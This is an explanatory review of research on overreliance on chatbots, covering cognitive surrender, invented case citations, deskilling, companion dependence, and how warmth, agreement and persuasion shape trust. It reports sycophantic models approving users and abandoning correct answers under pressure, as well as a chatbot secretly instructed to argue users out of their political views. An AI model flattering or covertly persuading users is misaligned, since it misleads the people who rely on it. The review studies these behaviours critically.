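In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether a chatbot's advice was right, so their experiments can show the benefits of following it as well as the harms. They looked for what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest.

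Participants solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

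In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

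The acceptance rate of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants who accepted them would have made the same mistake without it. Ibrahim and colleagues criticize such measures in general because they can't separate people who rely on the AI from people who already agree with it. The drop in correct solutions, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large.

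The same figures also provide the best argument against alarm. If the chatbot is right half the time, people with access to it solve about 51% of the problems on average, which is more than they solve alone. At the rates Shaw and Nave measured, access does more good than harm if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise the success rate to about 69% if people used it the same way. Shaw and Nave accept the general point and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

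People can judge a chatbot's answers more selectively when they have an incentive to be accurate and get feedback. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still solved only 45.5% of the problems, compared with 64.2% without a chatbot. Because they did better on their own than the other group, they also needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it, with a break-even point of about 53% accuracy.

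Time pressure had the opposite effect. With 30 seconds for each problem, people who regularly used the chatbot solved 12% of the problems it got wrong, compared with 20% when they had no time limit. When it was right, they solved 71%, about twice the share that people under the same time pressure solved without it. So hurried users had the most to gain from the chatbot, but they could rarely solve a problem when it was wrong.

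The third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. The 10-cent payments in the film experiments changed behaviour less, and the researchers don't describe giving any feedback with them. Jones and colleagues tested feedback separately. Their participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that was consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one did no better.

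People can learn to rely on a chatbot sensibly, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In daily life they often don't, which is probably the strongest evidence that overreliance is the main harm. For example, a traveller who believes a wrong answer about refunds and never files a claim will not discover the mistake.

### Invented cases in court filings

The participants in these experiments had little to lose, but lawyers risk their reputations when they file documents in court, and they have a professional duty to check them. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a minute or two. Yet lawyers file documents citing cases invented by chatbots often enough to suggest that people rely on chatbots even when checking is easy.

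UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reviews three years of such filings. The first to attract wide attention was in *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, where lawyers cited six court decisions that did not exist. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting similar cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

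Charlotin's database includes a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it misses hallucinations that no judge or opponent noticed. It covers the United States better than other countries, and it includes people who represent themselves, who find it harder than lawyers do to check a citation. Lawyers and self-represented people had both most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

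In one of the more serious cases, Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer, used ChatGPT while appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence. He gave it a transcript of the trial and other papers, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained invented police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. He could have checked the summary against the transcript, though for a whole trial this would have taken much longer than looking up a citation.

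A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for invented citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

These cases show that trained people sometimes skip an easy check even when the penalty for an error is heavy. Such carelessness may look similar elsewhere. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who let the most planted errors through tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections of the chatbot's text, while the more careful ones read the task first and edited what they pasted. But the database can't show how common such carelessness is, because it doesn't include lawyers who look up every case and delete the false ones. Charlotin, who started the project to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue,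 told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The recent fall in filings with hallucinations complicates the argument that overreliance is the main harm. Charlotin counted 462 such filings in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter, although he may yet find more. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. If he is right, bad filings fell mainly because chatbots invented fewer cases, and lawyers may be no more careful than before.

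That would not make the remaining errors harmless. Charlotin's database separates fabricated decisions from real ones that a filing misrepresents, and one British immigration case from November 2025 involved one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones. Misrepresentation is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the decision to discover that it doesn't support the argument, while anyone can discover in a minute that a decision doesn't exist.

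### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The harms discussed so far all depend on a false answer. Overreliance in the wider sense can also do damage when the answers are right, because people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to do it. Better models don't remove this harm, and they may make it worse by giving people less reason to keep in practice.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after.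 The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, cites the study in its discussion of how AI may affect human autonomy.

A fall of six percentage points in three months is striking, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could have contributed. The software was also not a chatbot. It draws boxes on a video, so the doctors may have lost a habit of visual attention that has no close equivalent in asking a chatbot for advice.

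*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that comes closer to ordinary chatbot use, with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. During maths practice, some pupils had only their notes and textbooks, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without a chatbot, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same.

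The practice scores would have misled any teacher who used them to judge what the pupils had learned. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study. However, the plain chatbot got many of the problems wrong, so false answers may account for some of the difference. The result for the hinting version also shows that heavy use of a chatbot doesn't have to interfere with learning. The harm seems to depend on whether the pupil still does the work.

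Ibrahim and colleagues add that lost skills can in turn increase the first kind of overreliance. People who no longer solve problems themselves become worse at judging when the AI has solved one badly, so they have less basis for deciding how much to rely on it. This is plausible, but showing it would take a study lasting years, and the experiments on cognitive surrender each lasted a single session.

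Overreliance may also harm people other than the user. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas and phrased them more similarly, even after they lost access to the model. Readers then get a narrower range of ideas, even if each writer is satisfied with the result.

### Dependence on companions

People also depend on chatbots for comfort. In recent US surveys, 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults said they used them for companionship. These figures come from *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with two companion services, Replika and Character.AI.

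Nguyen and colleagues distinguish emotional overreliance, which is a way of using an AI companion, from relational harm, which is the effect of that use on the person. They count reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or reduces the user's autonomy, and they set no limit on how much comfort is too much. They analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adults, leaving out those that consisted only of role play. Three to five coders read each conversation after the team had drawn up a list of 14 behaviours and 35 harms from earlier research.

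At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5% (12 conversations). The first figure depends on which behaviours are counted. The behaviour that appeared in the most conversations, 58, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its experiences. The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Many people would consider both normal uses of a companion app. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 16 conversations, and deferring to it on emotional judgements, such as whether one is overthinking a relationship, in 13. Only five contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to other people, and one showed compulsive returning.

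The behaviours were also concentrated in a few conversations, with five containing about 61% of the messages the coders marked. A typical user showed a few passing signs of overreliance, but a handful of users showed them constantly.

Negative emotions and dependency were the most common harms in the 12 conversations that contained one. One man told his AI companion that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking for his name. A woman discussing her boyfriend said it made her sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The chatbot may have only made her existing loneliness more visible.

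The study by Nguyen and colleagues is better evidence of what dependence looks like than of how much damage it does. They do not claim that overreliance caused the harms, and their categories would make such a claim difficult. Emotional dependence is on the list of behaviours and dependency is on the list of harms, so some of the overlap between the two lists is built in. The participants were all adults who volunteered to donate their chats, and there was no comparison group of similar people without an AI companion.

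The harm can be clearer when users lose the companion. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research on the closure of an app called Soulmate, whose users spoke of losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Their distress came from depending on something a company could switch off, not from a false answer. Yet the same dependence may have helped them until then. Some users credit companion apps with reducing their loneliness or even suicidal thoughts, and one of the participants with a recorded harm had told the chatbot that it had helped keep them alive.

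Many users of companion chatbots know that they are talking to a program and become attached anyway. A chatbot's claims about its feelings or its past are arguably misinformation, but correcting them would probably not end the dependence.

### When dependence is sensible

Few people could verify a train timetable or the dose printed on a medicine bottle, but nobody calls it overreliance when they act on them. Depending on a chatbot is no different in principle, as the break-even points in Shaw and Nave's experiments show. It is a problem only if the chatbot is worse than the user assumes or the user is giving up an ability they will need.

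The first of these should lose force as chatbots improve, and faster than Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. They are probably right that better models' errors are harder to catch, but the share of errors that users accept can't exceed 100%. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and users accept 8, close to the rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the developer halves the errors, users will accept at most 5, even if they stop checking altogether. When acceptance is already this high, a substantial fall in the error rate will nearly always outweigh any growth in carelessness.

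The total harm could still rise if people asked chatbots many more questions, or asked more serious ones and handed over whole tasks without checking the results. This is a real possibility because chatbot use is growing. But none of these experiments tests it, and it is a weaker claim than saying that better models make overreliance worse.

Similarly, losing a skill harms only people who still need it or others who rely on them having it. Most people who own a calculator have become worse at long division and are no worse off. The Polish doctors still examined some patients without the software, and those patients were worse off if the doctors' skills had really declined. If the doctors had always used the software, the relevant measure would have been how many growths they and the software found together. Pupils still need the skill itself, because exams without AI are meant to test it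 and later lessons build on it.

The wide definition of overreliance also makes the case look stronger than it is, because it combines unchecked citations, missed practice and attachment to companion apps, which have little in common except heavy use of a chatbot. The best experimental evidence is on people accepting wrong answers, which developers can reduce by making the answers more accurate. Overreliance is most clearly a separate harm when it involves skills and companionship, but the evidence there is thinner.

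People whose job is to check the AI may have the greatest need to keep their skills. A doctor who has stopped looking for growths is less able to notice one that the software has missed, and a lawyer who no longer reads judgments can't tell when a summary misstates one. The usual defence of depending on a good tool doesn't apply to them, because their employers keep them on partly in case the tool fails.

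## The case that unearned trust is the main harm

People who think unearned trust is the main harm believe the problem in the paracetamol example began months before the child had a fever, when the parent got good recipes and emails from the chatbot and came to expect good answers about everything. Because of that expectation, the parent accepted the figure without reading the leaflet. A correct figure would have kept the child safe that night, but the parent would have been just as ready to believe a wrong answer about another drug.

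The case depends on two claims. The first is that people trust a chatbot more because of features that reveal little about its accuracy, such as a friendly tone or a long explanation. The second is that trust changes what people do, leading them to accept errors and depend too much on the chatbot. Experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is weaker and harder to interpret.

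### Conversational style and warmth

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes false health information more believable. They told 477 people they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, but are less likely to do so when the machine is conversational.

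The researchers also tested a tool for checking whether evidence supported an answer. Some participants had no such tool, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to click it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked. The icon, which resembles the small-print warnings that many chatbots display, did not lower trust.

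Nearly half of the participants used the button when it was optional. Those participants may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the group that had to click provides the fairest test of the tool. Because every answer in the experiment was false, the results can't show whether the more conversational style also raised trust in correct answers, or whether the tool would have left that trust intact.

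People also trust medical errors that are less obvious than the claim that ginger treats cancer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the others, and physicians graded those for accuracy. Participants found the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and they tended to say they would follow the inaccurate advice.

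Warmth is a narrower cue than conversational style. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

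The odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot's answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one when the answer was wrong, and about 1.9 times as high when it was right. Yazan and colleagues stress the result for wrong answers because the effect on correct answers was not statistically significant, but it missed significance only narrowly. Warmth probably made people readier to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The effect may be larger than the experiment could show, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one).

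### Long and confident explanations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the answer it gives can serve as a measure of its confidence. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information about the model's confidence users miss as a result. Participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

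Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. They also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

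On the second measure, participants scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%. The models' probabilities therefore contained much information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached participants. Participants were also much worse calibrated than the models. On multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, this was mainly because participants were too confident.

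The amount of overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated how well they did. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also now old. But users may well still have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, because they are judging explanations on subjects they don't know.

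In a second set of experiments, the researchers changed the length and wording of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. Yet long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

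Participants were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's own confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two had matched. Participants' calibration improved, as did their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, so knowing when to doubt a chatbot helps most when the user can consult another source.

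### Seeming to think and to understand

People may also trust a chatbot because it seems to have a mind. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (such as reasoning and memory) and experience (such as happiness and fear). Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their choice. The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier test, and it was right about 62% of the time, as often as the participants were.

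Participants who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who saw more feeling in it took its advice slightly less often. Seeming human therefore involves more than one cue, and a chatbot that appears emotional may lose some authority on questions of fact. The accuracy of the advice made no clear difference to how often people took it, although the task gave them little chance to find out how accurate it was.

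Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not change them, so participants might have concluded that ChatGPT was intelligent because they had just followed its advice 15 times. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning how the AI worded its advice. They gave 462 working adults six similar questions about populations, and the AI always recommended the country the participant had not chosen. For some participants, it simply made the recommendation. For the others, it first acknowledged their perspective and described their choice as understandable, which gave them no information about the populations.

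| | Switched after a neutral message | Switched after an "understanding" message |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was right, AI was wrong | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Participant was wrong, AI was right | 26.3% | 39.4% |

The understanding message made people more likely to follow the AI in both situations. Participants had started with the right answer in 64% of cases, so the AI had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. At the rates in the table, the extra errors and corrections nearly cancel out, and the share of correct final answers changes by about half a percentage point.

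The experiment can't show which part of the message mattered, because the understanding version was also warmer, more personal and more elaborate. It also can't show how people would treat an adviser that sometimes agreed with them, as real chatbots very often do.

### Agreement

Flattery and agreement are probably the cues that have caused the most concern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

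The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of messages. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so there was no neutral chatbot for comparison.

People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rating its competence 8% higher and its moral character 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

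The other chatbot was instructed to treat participants as morally in the wrong, so some of the difference may come from people distrusting a critic. That distrust could have been reasonable, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. The result shows that people trust a chatbot that takes their side more than one that takes the other side, but it doesn't show that flattery raises trust above its ordinary level.

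*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special instructions, with versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated their trust in the default version at 4.26 out of 5 and in the objective version at 3.73. Neither sycophantic version earned significantly more trust than the default.

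In a separate test without participants, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. People trusted the objective version less than the default even though it withstood pressure better, but they had not seen it do so. The default is already quite sycophantic, which may be why people trusted the strongly sycophantic version no more. A company might gain no trust by making its chatbot more sycophantic, but could lose some by making it less so.

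Naveed and Fain note that they did not separate disagreement from tone. Participants also found the objective version less respectful, so a politer version might be just as accurate and lose less trust.

### Whether trust changes what people do

These experiments show that style can raise trust, or agreement with a chatbot, without any change in accuracy. For unearned trust to be the main harm, trust must also affect behaviour. In the population task, people who reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice on that task took the advice more often. The correlation was 0.58, so trust accounted for about a third of the variation in advice-taking (0.58² ≈ 0.34). For trust in ChatGPT's advice generally, the correlation was 0.41, or about 17% of the variation.

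The link was weaker in a study of professionals, who used a diagnostic system rather than a chatbot. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing the system's advice. The system was wrong about five of the lesions. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards its advice.

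Küper and colleagues report much higher figures for two measures of appropriate reliance, but their test statistics don't support them. They report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in how often doctors corrected their own mistakes after good advice, and 21% of the variation in how often they kept a right answer after bad advice. With one predictor, the share of variation explained is *F*/(*F* + *df*), where *df* is the residual degrees of freedom. Their *F* values of 13.9 and 10.2, with 222 degrees of freedom, imply shares of 5.9% and 4.4%. The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the published percentages are probably correlations misreported as shares of variation.

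The direction of the two effects is more informative than their size. Doctors who trusted the system more were better at accepting its correct advice and worse at rejecting its wrong advice. Yazan and colleagues found the same pattern in their factual quiz, where people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These differences cancelled out overall, but the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, the more trusting users would probably have scored higher overall than the less trusting ones.

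None of these correlations shows that trust caused the behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues asked about trust at the end, after participants had decided how often to follow the advice, and participants may have wanted their ratings to match those decisions. People who know little geography might also trust ChatGPT and follow it because they have no better source. In the quiz, anyone who checked the answers would have found that many were wrong and might then have reported less trust, so checking could have lowered trust, and low trust could also have led people to check.

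Using random assignment, Mizrak and colleagues showed that an understanding message changes behaviour, but not that it does so by raising trust, because they measured people's opinions of the AI after the decisions. A friendly message could also work by making disagreement feel rude. The face-matching research provides better causal evidence. Experimenters changed only what they told people about the software's accuracy, and people who believed it was highly accurate followed it more. An expectation of accuracy can therefore increase reliance, at least when someone explicitly states that accuracy.

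Other kinds of trust may matter less. In the population task, people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more general trust in it but were no more likely to take its advice. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about as often with the objective chatbot as with the default, even though they trusted the objective one less. They lost confidence in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% with the default. In the conspiracy experiments, people's trust in a chatbot rose after it argued for a theory, but those who had trusted AI more beforehand were not consistently easier to persuade.

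### Trust and checking

An obvious objection is that trust alone injures nobody. A parent can trust a chatbot far too much for years without harm if its answers about medicine doses happen to be right, or if someone else checks them. On this view, unearned trust is at most a risk factor, and the harm begins when someone acts on a false answer.

Defenders of the case can accept this and reply that trust affects which answers users check. Nobody can verify everything a chatbot tells them, so people look up the answers they doubt and use the rest. An error may do much more harm when the user sees no reason to check it than when the user doubts it and spends a few minutes looking it up.

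Yazan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this because they recorded which web pages participants opened, using a browser extension installed with participants' consent. Each of the six questions had a search button beside it. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI for every question and 63 for none. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to consult such sources. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it".

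Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. They searched somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but mostly they followed a personal habit. That changes the reply slightly, because trust seems to have affected which people checked the chatbot's errors more than which errors they checked. It also strengthens the argument in one respect, because if a person's habit of not checking carries over from biology to law, it may expose them to errors on many subjects. Correcting the chatbot's answers on one subject would then remove only part of the risk.

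However, checking does not always help. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, though those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict or mislead, so an ordinary search would probably help more with a paracetamol dose, which is printed on official leaflets.

People's poor sense of which answers to doubt also limits how many errors they can catch by checking. Suppose someone receives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and has time to check 20. Checking at random would catch two errors on average. If they checked the 20 answers they trusted least, and told right from wrong as well as the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, they would catch about three. If they chose the 20 by the models' own confidence instead, they would catch about five. The last two figures assume that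 confidence ratings follow bell curves. Lowering trust in every answer equally would not improve these numbers, because they would still trust the same 20 answers least.

A general fall in trust could also do harm. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologists began with a wrong answer and received correct advice, but they changed to the right answer in only 139. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer in 82 cases. The scoring gave no credit to a doctor who moved towards the right answer without crossing a threshold, but the group still seems to have missed many more correct diagnoses through too little trust than through too much.

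The claim that unearned trust also causes dependence has less support. Cheng and colleagues found that approval from a chatbot raised both trust and the intention to return, but people may return because the chatbot makes them feel better. In the population task, frequent users of companion apps were more likely than others to attribute consciousness to ChatGPT and less likely to take its advice. People can evidently be attached to a chatbot without believing it is accurate.

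Lost skills are even harder to blame on unearned trust, because people can lose a skill by relying on a chatbot that deserves their trust.

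## The case that these harms are overrated

Most parents who ask a chatbot about paracetamol probably get a usable answer, and a few may avoid giving their child an overdose as a result. People who think the three harms are overrated start from cases like these. They argue that false or slanted output rarely changes what people believe, that people lose more by ignoring correct answers than by accepting wrong ones, and that chatbots also correct false beliefs.

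### The demand for misinformation

In 2023 many commentators expected generative AI to fill the internet with convincing lies. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called these fears overblown, arguing that how much misinformation people consume depends mainly on demand. Falsehoods were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of the misinformation, and they already had plenty to choose from.

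They were also sceptical that AI would make misinformation more convincing. Photoshop had made good fakes possible for decades, and AI could help reliable journalists too. Reliable content was so much more common that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance towards misinformation. AI could tailor messages to each reader, but it did little to change the expensive part, which was reaching people.

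Most of this concerns people who use AI to deceive others. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the errors that chatbots make unprompted, partly because the models were changing so fast. They expected such errors to mislead people with low online literacy, but saw no clear way for them to spread and endanger society. That may be right, but a wrong dose can poison a child without spreading to anyone else. The argument about demand doesn't apply to these errors either. People who seek out conspiracy websites generally want what they find there, whereas the parent asking about a dose wants the correct one.

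The 2024 elections seemed to support the sceptics. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the large effects many people predicted did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. It cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If campaigns spend billions of dollars and move so few voters, it would be surprising if a chatbot could move many.

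Later experiments have weakened part of the sceptics' case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the average shift in opinion in that research at about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and reports that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little, as the sceptics had expected. Including more factual claims made the models much more persuasive, but some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate, according to Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*.

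Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than human opponents, including world championship debaters, even though the researchers gave the debaters time to prepare and offered them £1,000 bonuses. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

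Simon now accepts that AI can persuade people, but argues that getting their attention is much harder. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly contrasts the strong experimental results with a lack of evidence that AI is persuading people outside experiments. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) leans toward the same view but warns that it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive current systems are. In all these experiments, the researchers had arranged for people to discuss the subject.

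### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a slanted chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks and came to trust it slightly more. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

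For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers gave the covert chatbot a good chance of success. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the subject fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one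 mention.

| Measure of the shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift may be zero. The effect on the full scale was barely statistically significant, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

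This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change its users' politics by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It would also risk losing customers, since participants in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than participants with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

The 21-point shift points to the opposite conclusion. It came from the same pool of voters on the same policy, so the small covert effect can't mean that these people were hard to persuade. They mostly didn't have the conversation that would have persuaded them. The lack of a conversation protects people from arguments about basic income, since few of them ever bring it up, but it doesn't protect the parent, who starts the conversation, asks about the dose and reads the answer closely.

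But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the covert arguments because of the experiment, twice the figure for the whole group. The effect of the open conversation was still about five times as large. The covert chatbot used a median of 54 words on basic income when the topic came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a passing remark is probably easy to ignore. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

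The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was presumably strongest. In a separate test, a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. This fading matters less when someone acts on an answer at once, as the parent does.

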